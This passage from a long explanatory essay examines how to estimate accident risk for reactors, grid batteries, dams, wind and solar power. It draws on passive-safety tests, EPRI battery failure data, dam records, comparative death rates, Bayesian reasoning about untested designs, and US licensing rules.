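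Suppose an analyst calculates that power cuts would cause 20 core damage accidents per million reactor-years at a plant, small leaks 5 and pump faults 1. If all three figures are three times too low, the total is badly wrong, but better generators are still probably the best use of the owner's money. The ranking of causes is unreliable only if the errors affect some causes much more than others. If the analyst left out fires that would cause 50 more accidents over the same period, the owner would spend money on generators when fire protection would do more good. Rasmussen's team made a similar mistake by treating fires as unimportant.

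Defenders also say that critics often blame risk studies for missing accidents outside their scope, such as those in the pools where plants store used fuel. Many studies exclude these pools, so a pool accident would not show that a core damage frequency was wrong.

Comparisons of nuclear power with other technologies also need to include accidents that do not damage the reactor core. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, argued that counting only core damage made plants look safer than they were, and that the NRC had not set minimum standards for the calculations. Without common standards, one plant's calculated risk may be lower than another's only because its analysis was less thorough.

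Boeing's 787 analysis covered short circuits inside battery cells but wrongly predicted their consequences, so limited scope does not excuse the estimate.

An error that affects every cause equally does little harm if owners mainly use the results to choose repairs. It matters a great deal when someone compares a reactor's calculated risk with a gas plant's death rate, which doesn't contain the same error. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government carry out similar risk assessments for other ways of generating electricity. That would make the comparison fairer, although two calculations can still leave out different things.

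### Switching off a reactor's cooling

Engineers can check part of a calculation by deliberately starting an accident, as they have done at several reactors designed to keep the fuel from overheating even when normal cooling stops.

| Reactor and date | Heat output at the start | What the engineers stopped | Control rods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, United States, April 1986 | 62.5 megawatts (full power) | Pumped flow of sodium through the core | Out | Chain reaction died down, no damage |
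| EBR-II, same day | 62.5 megawatts (full power) | Removal of heat from the reactor | Out | Chain reaction died down, no damage |
| HTR-PM, China, August and September 2023 | 200 megawatts (80% of full power) | All powered cooling | In | Temperature stable within 35 hours |
| HTTR, Japan, March 2024 | 30 megawatts (full power) | All helium circulators | Out | Power near zero within 15 minutes |

EBR-II was a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. On 3 April 1986, engineers set its safety system not to shut the reactor down automatically, then stopped the pumps that circulated sodium through the core. The core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped without splitting atoms, and the chain reaction slowed. The temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell. Later that day, the engineers returned the reactor to full power and cut off the flow that carried its heat away, with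 a similar result. *Results and Implications of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Safety Demonstration* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1988) reports that the reactor shut down without help from the operators or any special device in the core.

The engineers had worked up to this gradually. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* describes tests in May 1985 at reduced power, which kept the fuel well below the temperature at which it could start to melt together with its metal cladding. The measurements agreed well with predictions the engineers had made beforehand, which is good evidence that they understood the physics and had not merely been lucky.

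The HTR-PM, at Shidaowan in China, is a commercial plant with two reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts of heat. Helium cools them, and their fuel is in graphite balls containing thousands of tiny coated particles that withstand very high temperatures. Power Magazine reports that engineers tested one reactor in August 2023 and the other in September. According to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, they cut power to the helium blowers and water pumps and isolated the steam generators. The control rods went in, so the tests showed that the reactors could get rid of their decay heat but not that they could stop the chain reaction without the rods. IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor* reports that the temperature stabilized within 35 hours.

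The tests began at 200 megawatts, so the reactor had to lose about 14 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown, compared with 17.5 megawatts after a shutdown from full power. Engineers can calculate the effect of this difference fairly reliably, but they have not tested it at this plant.

Engineers at the HTTR, a small helium-cooled test reactor in Japan, started a test at full power and deliberately kept the control rods out. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes as the core warmed up. About 14 hours later, the chain reaction briefly picked up again because the core had cooled and a gas that absorbs neutrons had decayed. The power then settled at about 1.2% of full power. The fuel stayed below its design limit of 1,600°C throughout.

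According to the JAEA's list of tests, the engineers stopped the helium circulators in this March 2024 test but left on the separate system that cools the outside of the reactor vessel. They had stopped both in 2022, but at only 30% power. The tests therefore don't directly show what would happen if the reactor lost both at full power.

### From one test to an accident rate

A reactor's response to a power cut is much more predictable than a coin toss, because decay heat falls at a known rate and heat flows through graphite and steel according to well-understood laws. If the measured temperatures also match the predictions, engineers can learn more about that event from a single test than from hundreds of accident-free reactor-years. Without this predictability, the two successful HTR-PM tests would be very weak evidence, since a reactor with a 78% chance of failing each test would still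 pass both 5% of the time.

The result applies only to reactors similar in the relevant ways. EBR-II produced about a fiftieth as much heat as a large commercial reactor. A larger core has less surface for its volume, so neutrons escape less easily, and expansion may not slow the chain reaction as effectively. The HTR-PM has an advantage because its designers tested the commercial reactor itself, and a larger plant could use more reactors of the same size. But corrosion or a blocked air passage could make passive cooling less effective after forty years than it was in 2023.

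A successful test also covers only the event the engineers chose. GRS lists other possible accidents for the HTR-PM. Its steam generators run at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could let steam into the core. That would speed up the chain reaction, damage the graphite and open the safety valves. Air could also get in through two leaks at once and react with the hot graphite, although GRS considers that relatively unlikely. The plant has no pressure-tight containment like those around most water-cooled reactors, so it relies mainly on the coated fuel particles to hold radioactive material. For such reasons, GRS rejects the claim that the reactor is "inherently safe" and says only that it has inherently safe characteristics.

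Engineers could test some of these events on models or single components, but they are unlikely to let steam into the core of a working commercial reactor, because the test could destroy the plant. Chernobyl Unit 4 exploded during a turbine test.

Even a perfect test can show only what happens after an event, not how often the event occurs. Suppose a gas-cooled reactor loses all power once every 20 years, and a steam leak damages its fuel once every 100,000 years. A test could show that the power cuts are harmless, which would make the reactor much safer than one that needs pumps. But its accident rate would still be at least one per 100,000 years, and engineers would have to estimate the rate of damaging steam leaks from how often steam generator tubes leak and how often the valves that isolate them fail to close.

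## Dams, grid batteries, wind and solar

Nuclear engineers rely on calculations and tests partly because reactor accidents are rare. Batteries, dams, wind turbines and solar panels have accidents more often, so their accident records should be easier to use. How much easier depends on how bad the worst accident can be and how fast designs change.

### Grid batteries

A grid battery stores electricity in thousands of lithium-ion cells. Its main danger is thermal runaway, in which a cell heats up faster than it can cool, gives off flammable gas and overheats its neighbours. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit that works with power companies, lists such accidents in its *BESS Failure Incident Database* (BESS stands for battery energy storage system). The database reports that the failure rate fell by 99% between 2018 and 2025.

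To get the rate for a year, EPRI divides that year's incidents by all the capacity installed worldwide so far. Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage failure incident rate dropped 97% between 2018 and 2023* puts the rate at about 9.2 incidents per gigawatt in 2018 and 0.2 in 2023. EPRI has since switched to gigawatt-hours, which measure how much energy a battery holds, and reports a fall of 98% by 2024 and 99% by 2025. The number of incidents changed much less. In February 2025, EPRI's public list showed these totals:

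| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 16 | 14 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 8 |

EPRI's list covers batteries that serve the grid or a business, but not home batteries. An incident counts if a fault in the battery system increased the danger, usually through fire or explosion, so a battery that burns in a wildfire doesn't count. EPRI finds most incidents through news reports, mainly in English, and the rate it calculates includes another 33 incidents that are not public.

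According to EPRI Journal (2024), grid battery capacity grew from 1 gigawatt in 2018 to 65 in 2023. At the 2018 failure rate, there would have been about 600 incidents in 2023, but EPRI listed 15. Its list is certainly incomplete. EPRI counted 12 incidents for 2022 in September 2024 and 15 five months later, so the total for 2024 may rise too. Only five of the 95 incidents listed by February 2025 were in China, which has more grid batteries than any other country. Still, the failure rate has fallen unless EPRI is missing nearly all recent failures.

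The size of the improvement is less certain, partly because 2018 was an exceptionally bad year. All 16 incidents listed for 2018 were in South Korea, where generous subsidies had raised the number of installed systems from 30 in 2013 to 947 in 2018 without robust safety standards. About 1.7% of South Korea's systems had a listed failure that year.

Battery systems have also become larger. Half of those that failed in 2018 held 6 megawatt-hours or less, while some recent systems hold hundreds. If the average system had become ten times larger, the 46-fold fall in the failure rate per gigawatt up to 2023 would be less than a fivefold fall per system. Which measure is better depends on the cause of failure. Bad cells should cause failures in proportion to capacity, but one badly programmed control system may be about as likely to cause a failure at a small site as at a large one.

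### What engineers changed

To find out why batteries failed, EPRI (2024) worked with a battery software company and a US national laboratory. They had enough information to classify only 26 of the 81 incidents then on the list. The most common cause was poor integration, assembly or construction, such as faulty wiring or a leaking coolant pipe. The next most common was operation outside safe limits, and seven of those cases were in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. The investigators could trace only three of the 26 failures directly to the cells.

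EPRI concludes that cells are not the main cause of grid battery failures, contrary to a widespread assumption. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a fire can destroy traces of a manufacturing defect, as EPRI acknowledges, and many of the control failures were failures to keep cells within their limits. Companies also often keep their investigations private, so the 26 failures with known causes may not be typical of the other 55.

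Some changes since 2018 make a fire less likely to start, while others limit how far it spreads. WECC's *Moss Landing BESS Fire Report* (2025), from the organization that oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes several of them:

- Many developers have moved from cells with nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC) to lithium iron phosphate (LFP). NMC cells can become unstable at 160°C and burn at up to 800°C. LFP cells stay stable up to about 230°C and reach about 620°C in thermal runaway.
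- Most new sites use separate outdoor containers instead of one large building, so that a fire has to cross a gap to spread.
- Engineers now test whether thermal runaway in one cell spreads through a module, a full unit and finally an installation. The first edition of the main American installation standard, NFPA 855, came out only in 2020.

The new designs have had their own flaws. In 2023, three of the four failures that EPRI attributed to design happened in New York and Idaho and involved the same product, whose enclosure let water into the battery compartment. No record of older batteries could have revealed this flaw. Factory inspections can find defects before batteries fail. EPRI cites inspections by the consultancy Clean Energy Associates that found defects in the fire suppression systems of 26% of the units examined.

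### The fire at Moss Landing

The battery that burned at Moss Landing in California on 16 January 2025 had once been the largest in the world. It could hold 1,200 megawatt-hours, nearly ten times as much as all 16 systems on EPRI's list for 2018 combined, yet EPRI counts it as one incident. The owner, Vistra, had stacked 4,539 racks of NMC cells two high on two floors of an old power station's turbine hall. The design was complete before the first edition of NFPA 855 was published.

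Vistra began a routine capacity test at 11:00 that involved fully charging the battery. A fire alarm went off at 14:48. Two hours later, firefighters turned off the overhead sprinklers because they weren't working, and by about 18:00 flames had broken through the roof. The authorities evacuated the surrounding area and closed part of a highway. The fire destroyed the battery, and its remains caught fire again a month later.

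WECC leaves the cause of the fire to other teams that are investigating it, but says the racks had gone through the standard fire test. A test on a few racks can't show what thousands would do in one hall, just as a test of one cell didn't show how a whole Boeing 787 battery would burn.

The fire is therefore little help in estimating how often a new outdoor LFP battery will fail. It is good evidence of how badly a fire can spread in a crowded building, which matters for the indoor batteries still running. *Global BESS failure rates declined 99% between 2018 and 2025* (Bonner, 2026) reports EPRI's latest finding that indoor sites have more than their share of incidents and suffer more damage in them. EPRI recommends that owners review and retrofit early systems.

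Putting grid batteries in separate containers doesn't guarantee that a fire stays small. In 2021, a coolant leak at the Victoria Big Battery in Australia started a fire that spread from one outdoor unit to a second. Later tests may have dealt with that weakness, and WECC writes that tests have proven the loss will be limited to one container. But tests can cover only the arrangements and weather that engineers try.

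Moss Landing also had earlier warnings. EPRI's list includes an incident in the same building in September 2021, nine months after it opened, and two at neighbouring batteries in 2022. The second 2022 incident began after rain got in past a badly fitted vent shield. Alarms recorded the fault two days before that fire, but the system did not pass them on properly to the operator.

WECC suspects that a high state of charge makes fires more likely, and cites a study in which 18 of 23 South Korean battery fires happened above 95% charge. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how often those batteries were nearly full. The physical explanation, that a fuller battery has more energy to release, is better evidence. If an owner normally stops charging at 90% and goes higher only for an annual test, most of the battery's safe operating history is weak evidence about the risk on the day of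 the test.

So far, battery accidents have hurt few people. EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe del EPRI desmitifica el peligro de incendios* (2026) reports that EPRI's latest analysis covers 150 incidents, of which 18 involved an explosion and 93% caused no injuries or deaths. Bonner adds that no member of the public had an acute injury. By the rule of three, 150 incidents with no such injury show only that fewer than about 2% of incidents cause one. Injury counts also leave out other harm. In October 2026, NextEra Energy agreed to suspend two batteries on Long Island because a fire suppression agent from a 2023 incident might have contaminated drinking water.

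### Better designs or a young fleet?

In EPRI's root-cause study, 72% of the battery failures at a known age happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation. Most batteries are new, so the share could be this high even if new batteries were no more dangerous than old ones. If capacity doubles every year, three-quarters of it is always less than two years old, and about 75% of failures would happen in the first two years if age made no difference. Capacity grew slightly faster than that between 2018 and 2023.

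According to Bonner, EPRI's 2026 analysis finds that failure rates fall as a system ages and are lower for systems installed more recently. These two effects are hard to separate because every six-year-old battery in 2025 was also a 2019 design. EcoPortal reports that EPRI considers the small sample the main limitation of its analysis.

Better designs, safer operating limits, the end of South Korea's rushed installations and the growth in system size are more likely explanations for the falling failure rate than the youth of the fleet. The fleet was just as young in 2018, when capacity more than doubled in a year, and if new batteries do fail more often, a young fleet should have a higher failure rate than a mature one.

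The grid battery fleet is too young to show how batteries behave when they are old. The oldest failed system of known age on EPRI's list in February 2025 had run for 7.6 years, and owners often expect to use a battery for fifteen or more. If seals and wiring deteriorated so much that batteries over twelve years old failed ten times as often, today's overall failure rate would be almost the same, because hardly any grid batteries are that old.

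### Dams

Dams have a long record, but much of it comes from structures that nobody would build today. In the standard statistics, published in 1995, the International Commission on Large Dams found that 2.2% of large dams built up to 1950 had failed, compared with less than 0.5% of those built later. These figures exclude China, and therefore the Banqiao dam failure.

Older dams had also had more time to fail, but the commission found that about 70% of failures came within ten years of completion. If that share applies to the older group, about 1.5% of those dams failed in their first decade, still three times the total for the later group. Better design and construction probably account for much of the difference. The 2.2% figure may also overstate the danger from old dams still standing, because many of the worst have already failed.

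The type of dam also matters. Dams of earth and rock usually fail because floodwater flows over the top or because water erodes a channel through the inside. Concrete dams more often fail because of the ground beneath them. An engineer assessing a dam would therefore examine the size of the spillway, which releases excess water, if the dam is earth, and the rock underneath if it is concrete.

The world's roughly 60,000 large dams accumulate about three times as many years of operation every year as nuclear reactors have in their entire history. That record is long enough to estimate how often dams fail, but not how many people the next failure will kill. In May 2020, the Edenville dam in Michigan collapsed after officials had told about 10,000 people to leave, and nobody died. In September 2023, two dams above the Libyan city of Derna failed at night during a storm, and the flood killed thousands.

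Suppose 1,000 dams each fail once in 10,000 years on average. Nobody lives below 990 of them, but each of the other ten stands above a town where a failure would kill 10,000 people. The average across the group is one death per 100 dam-years, but the expected toll is zero for the 990 dams and one death a year for each of the other ten. If a town grows below one of the 990, the danger increases without any change to the dam or its record.

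Some dam disasters don't appear in a count of failed dams. In 1963, a landslide fell into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy and pushed a wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people but leaving the dam standing.

A dam's record also becomes less useful with age. At Oroville in California, the main spillway broke up in February 2017, almost fifty years after the dam opened, and the authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people. The spillway had carried larger flows decades earlier. Investigators found weaknesses in the original design and construction that later deterioration had made worse, so the earlier flows had not shown that the spillway was still strong enough.

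Flood risk can also change over a dam's life. Suppose engineers built a dam to withstand any flood smaller than the 1-in-1,000-year flood, but a warmer climate or paved land upstream makes a flood of that size a 1-in-250-year event. The chance of going sixty years without such a flood falls only from 94% to 79%, so a clean record is weak evidence of which risk the dam faces. Yet the chance of at least one such flood in the next fifty years rises from 5% to 18%. Engineers could detect the change much sooner from recent rainfall and river data than from the dam's accident record.

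### Wind and solar

Most deaths in wind and solar power are occupational. Workers fall, get electric shocks or are struck by heavy parts, usually one at a time. A turbine fire in the Netherlands in October 2013 killed two mechanics, which made it a severe accident by the standards of wind power. A helicopter or boat accident involving an offshore crew could kill more, but no accident at a wind or solar farm could kill as many people as the Banqiao dam failure did.

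An average death rate is more reliable when accidents are small and frequent. The database behind the published death rates covers 1990 to 2013, when wind farms worldwide produced roughly 3,000 terawatt-hours. At 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour, that implies about 120 deaths, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the search for accidents was complete.

Solar panels produced only about 400 terawatt-hours in those years, so the published rate of 0.02 deaths per terawatt-hour implies about eight deaths. With so few deaths, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.04. Solar panels now produce several times as much electricity each year as they did in that whole period, so a new count could give a much better estimate.

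Rooftop falls are probably the largest omission. When a roofer dies in a fall while fitting panels, officials may record it as a construction death. If four people take two days to install a five-kilowatt system, a megawatt of such systems takes about seven worker-years. About 50 in every 100,000 American roofers die at work each year, and at that rate the installation would cause 0.0035 deaths. Over 25 years, the panels might produce 0.03 terawatt-hours, which gives about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour, six times the published rate. This estimate is probably too high, since installers do some of their work on the ground, but rooftop solar could still be considerably more dangerous than large solar farms.

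Wind power has changed more than solar since 2013. Turbines of the 1990s usually had a capacity below one megawatt, while the largest offshore turbines now exceed 15 megawatts. Offshore capacity grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2013 to about 75 in 2023. Crews at sea have to transfer from boats, lift heavier parts and wait longer for rescue. But one large turbine replaces many small ones, so workers may make fewer climbs for each terawatt-hour. The historical safety record doesn't show which effect is larger.

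The records also leave out most deaths in supply chains, such as those in mines, steelworks and silicon factories. EPRI lists accidents in battery manufacturing, transport and recycling separately, so they don't count toward the battery failure rate. One was a fire and explosion at a Missouri recycling plant in October 2024 that forced an evacuation. Firefighting foam may have killed fish along three miles of river. Reactors and gas plants have supply chains too, so adding supply-chain deaths for only one technology would make the comparison worse.

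### Which records deserve the most trust

For predicting deaths at a plant someone might build now, a reasonable order is:

| Rank | Technology | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind | Many small accidents and a limited worst case, but the record has little experience of large offshore turbines |
| 2 | Solar | An even smaller worst case, but few recorded deaths and probably many missing rooftop falls |
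| 3 | Grid batteries | Plenty of early failures and few injuries, but fast-changing designs and almost no old systems |
| 4 | Dams | Very long experience of failures, but the death toll depends mainly on the site, and one disaster dominates the total |

The order of the last two depends on whether the question is how often a structure fails or how many people die. Dams would come first if only the failure rate mattered, because engineers have far more experience with them and build them more slowly than battery makers change their products. For deaths, a tenfold error in the battery failure rate would probably matter less than whether a dam is upstream of a city.

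## Comparisons that combine records with calculation

Anyone comparing a wind farm with a reactor that has not yet been built has to compare the wind farm's accident record with an estimate from the reactor's maker. The best-known comparison of this kind comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre whose accident database is also the source of the lower death toll for the Banqiao dam.

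The Paul Scherrer Institute chooses its risk assessment method based on the available evidence. According to its *Risk Assessment*, it relies on past accidents wherever it can, as it does for fossil fuels and hydropower. It uses a simplified probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power, and combines the available data with modelling and expert judgement for newer renewables.

### Fifty years of accidents in the OECD

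*Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition* (Spada and Burgherr, 2023) applies this approach to OECD countries from 1970 to 2020. It counts deaths from accidents anywhere in a fuel's supply chain, including mines and pipelines, but not deaths from air pollution.

| Energy source | Years | Accidents | Deaths | Fewest deaths for an accident to count | Share used for scaling |
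|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1970–2020 | 113 | 2,691 | 5 | none |
| Oil | 1970–2020 | 214 | 3,977 | 5 | none |
| Natural gas | 1970–2020 | 127 | 1,537 | 5 | none |
| Hydropower | 1970–2020 | 16 | 116 | 1 | 45% |
| Hydrogen | 1990–2020 | 27 | 56 | 1 | 10% |
| Biogas | 1995–2020 | 10 | 22 | 1 | 30% |
| Biomass | 2000–2020 | 18 | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| Wind | 1996–2020 | 57 | 61 | 1 | 5% |

Spada and Burgherr counted fossil fuel accidents only if they killed at least five people. The other technologies have had so few accidents of that size that Spada and Burgherr counted every fatal one. They then multiplied each of these technologies' death rate by the share of its accidents that had killed five or more, to make the rates comparable.

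The scaling cuts wind's death rate to a twentieth. Without it, wind would have a higher death rate than coal, with 61 deaths over 845 gigawatt-years of output (a gigawatt-year is about 8.8 terawatt-hours) compared with coal's 2,691 over 65,621. That comparison would be unfair, because the coal figure leaves out every accident that killed fewer than five people. But wind power mostly kills people one at a time, so the scaling removes nearly all the deaths that happened. The scaled figures describe the risk of severe accidents and are a poor guide to how many workers each technology kills.

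The method is also rough. Severe accidents kill more people than minor ones, so their share of deaths is larger than their share of accidents. If three of the ten biogas accidents killed at least five people each, those three must have caused 15 of the 22 deaths, or 68%. Scaling by deaths instead of accidents would more than double the rate for biogas. For wind, a share of 5% would mean about three severe accidents, but with 61 deaths in 57 fatal accidents, at most one could have killed five people.

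After scaling, oil has the highest death rate, followed by coal, gas and biogas. The rates for hydrogen, nuclear power and most renewables are ten to ten thousand times lower than those for fossil fuels. The EPR has the lowest rate, well below that of the older pressurised water reactors that make up much of today's fleet. But nuclear power also has the highest maximum death toll from a single accident. Coal is second, because of an explosion that killed 301 people at the Soma mine in Turkey in 2014.

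The choice of countries and years favours hydropower. It excludes Banqiao because China is not an OECD member. Italy is a member, but the wave at Vajont, which killed about 2,000 people there, is excluded because it happened in 1963, seven years before the count begins. Leaving out air pollution favours coal far more. The count includes 2,691 deaths from coal accidents across the whole OECD in half a century, whereas Henneman and colleagues attributed 460,000 deaths to American coal plants in about two decades.

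### Ranking a calculated rate against a counted one

Spada and Burgherr took their nuclear death rates from a calculation, so the rates include no deaths from Fukushima, although Japan is an OECD member and the accident happened within the period they studied. Our World in Data attributes 2,314 deaths to Fukushima. Dividing that number by all the nuclear electricity produced worldwide from 1965 to 2021 gives about 0.21 deaths per gigawatt-year, which is higher than the rate for coal, oil or gas in this comparison. Dividing by the OECD's output alone would give an even higher rate. Counting only the one death that the Japanese government attributes to radiation would put nuclear power back near the bottom of the ranking.

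The figures for maximum consequences mix methods, which makes nuclear power look worse by comparison. The maximum for reactors is the worst accident in a model, including cancers that would appear years later, while the maximum for every other technology is the worst accident that has occurred. Spada and Burgherr acknowledge that the other technologies could have a worse accident than any so far. All the hydropower accidents in their data killed a total of 116 people, but a model of a large dam failing above a city would produce a far higher death toll.

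A fairer comparison would use the same method for hydropower and nuclear power. Spada and Burgherr note that the calculated risk from hydropower can be similar to that from older pressurised water reactors, even though hydropower has a good record in OECD countries.

Ranking a calculated rate against a counted one is still reasonable if the gap between them is larger than the likely errors. Suppose a calculation gives 0.01 deaths per terawatt-hour for a new reactor, and a count gives 20 for a coal plant. The calculation would have to be 2,000 times too low to reverse the order. If the reactor were compared with a wind farm at 0.03, an error of a factor of three would be enough to erase the gap, and the Rasmussen report may have been wrong by more than that about light-water reactors. The EPR's lead over the best renewables in Spada and Burgherr's ranking is much larger, roughly a hundredfold.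 Even a lead that large isn't conclusive, because a calculation for a design with almost no record could be too low by a similar factor if it left out an important cause of accidents.

### Combining a maker's claim with the old record

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a maker's calculation and the record of older plants. Suppose a company claims that its new reactor will have one core damage accident per million reactor-years, or 10⁻⁶. Older reactors have had about 3 per 10,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the worldwide rate of core melts at commercial reactors with Fukushima counted once. The analyst thinks it equally likely that the claim is right and that the new design is no better than the old fleet. The expected accident rate is then

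0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.5 × (3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

or about one accident per 6,600 reactor-years. Even though the analyst gives the company a 50% chance of being right, the expected rate is 150 times what the company claims, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the company is wrong.

Now suppose the new reactors run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take a fleet of fifty about twenty years. If the claim is right, the chance of such a record is e^(−0.001), or 99.9%. If the reactors are no better than the old fleet, it is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The probability that the claim is right becomes

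0.999 / (0.999 + 0.741) ≈ 57%

and the expected rate falls only from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Two decades without an accident have barely changed the estimate, because the old fleet would probably have had a clean record over the same exposure. The analyst would need about 10,000 accident-free reactor-years to become 95% sure of the claim.

An accident would be much more informative. If the new reactors had one in their first 1,000 reactor-years, the probability that the claim was right would drop from 50% to about 0.4%.

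The analyst's initial confidence matters more than the clean record does:

| Initial confidence in the claim | Expected accidents per million reactor-years, at the start | After 1,000 accident-free reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 261 |
| 50% | 151 | 128 |
| 90% | 31 | 24 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

If tests and outside reviews justified raising the analyst's confidence from 50% to 90%, they would have the same effect as about 7,300 accident-free reactor-years. This is the main reason to study a new design closely before building it in large numbers.

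### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The same reasoning appears in a more general form in a paper about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

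P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

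For the reactor in the previous example, the possibility of a faulty calculation adds more to the estimated risk than the calculated rate does once the chance of a fault exceeds about 1 in 300, since 3 × 10⁻⁴ is 300 times 10⁻⁶. A calculation for a whole reactor covers thousands of components and relies on many judgements about human error, so it would have to be extraordinarily reliable to keep the chance of a fault below 1 in 300.

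Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, where an error can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. These rates are imperfect stand-ins for the error rate of reactor studies, but they make a rate below 1 in 1,000 look optimistic.

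One of their examples is a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. The study put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. When they corrected it, the estimated risk went down, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean the danger is greater than it seemed.

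Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound, as happened in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Reactor studies have mostly had the same weakness, such as leaving out floods or underestimating fires.

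When a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the calculation nearly always raises the estimate, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

Another objection is that the argument could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can rule out a disaster completely. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to do so. They also say the method is worth using only when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. Reactors are a less extreme case than colliders that might destroy the planet, but the difference between the claimed and old accident rates still matters. Today's fleet of 417 reactors would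 have a core damage accident about once in 2,400 years at the claimed rate, and about once in eight years at the old one.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses *Probing the Improbable* to criticize risk assessments for leading-edge experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, the calculated number makes no practical difference, and a judge would do better to ask how reliable the argument behind it is.

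### Who chooses the starting odds?

The most serious objection to the combined estimate is that the even odds were a judgement. Someone who trusted the company could have started at 99% instead of 50% and got an expected rate nearly forty times lower. Nobody can tell from accident records which starting point is right, so the formula may make a personal opinion look like a measurement.

That is true, but every alternative also involves a judgement. Taking the company's figure at face value means being 100% sure of it, and ignoring the calculation means being 100% sure that it is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative assessments. People have nothing better to work with when they must make a choice, even if they choose to do nothing.

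The assumption about how dangerous the reactor is if the claim is wrong deserves as much attention as the odds. In the example, a false claim meant the reactor was as dangerous as the old fleet. If it meant only that the true rate was ten times the claimed one, even odds would give an expected rate of 5.5 per million reactor-years instead of 151. An engineer with good evidence that the new reactor couldn't melt in a power cut might reasonably prefer the second assumption. Analysts can deal with this by publishing results for several starting points, as in the table above, and explaining what evidence would justify each. Littlewood and colleagues' conservative method for replaced systems also requires a judgement about how likely the new design is to be no worse than the old one.

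### Licensing a reactor with no record

A new reactor has no record when regulators decide whether it may run, and they usually don't try to rank it against other technologies. In a response to public comments on its newest licensing rule, the NRC (2026) writes that its requirements "are not intended to establish reactor safety by comparison". A reactor has to meet the agency's safety requirements whether or not a wind farm or an older reactor would be safer.

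Tests and prototypes reduce the chance that a safety calculation is wrong. American rules let an applicant use analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination to show that a new safety feature works. The applicant can also build a prototype, and the NRC may then put extra conditions on its site and operation. A test is most useful if engineers predict the results first, as they did for EBR-II.

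Safety margins reduce the harm if the calculation is wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that a reactor's fuel would reach 1,200°C in the worst accident they can foresee, and the fuel stays intact up to 1,600°C. Their calculation could be 400 degrees too low without any damage to the fuel. Similarly, a containment building or a site far from a city protects people even from accidents that nobody foresaw.

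Regulators can also let a plant start in stages. Operators first run the reactor at almost no power, then raise the power in steps and compare measurements with predictions at each one. Under the NRC's older two-step process, a company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it runs the plant, so the agency can consider what the builders learned.

One commenter wanted the new rule to go further and have a small panel of specialists oversee each new type of reactor until it had five to seven years of operating experience. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind designs would be challenging to review, but replied that early discussions with applicants, inspections and oversight could largely serve the same purpose.

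Seven years with one reactor would provide almost no direct evidence about severe accidents. Even if none occurred, the rule of three would exclude only rates above one per 2.3 reactor-years. But a fault that occurred once a year on average, such as a leaking seal, would almost certainly appear in that time. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a severe-accident calculation by testing whether it also predicts smaller, more common failures correctly. Waiting before building copies would also limit how many reactors shared a flaw.

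### The American rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently changed how it licenses reactors that have no track record. Nuclear News reports that President Trump issued four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. If the NRC dropped that model, the calculated death toll of a reactor accident would fall without any change to the reactor.

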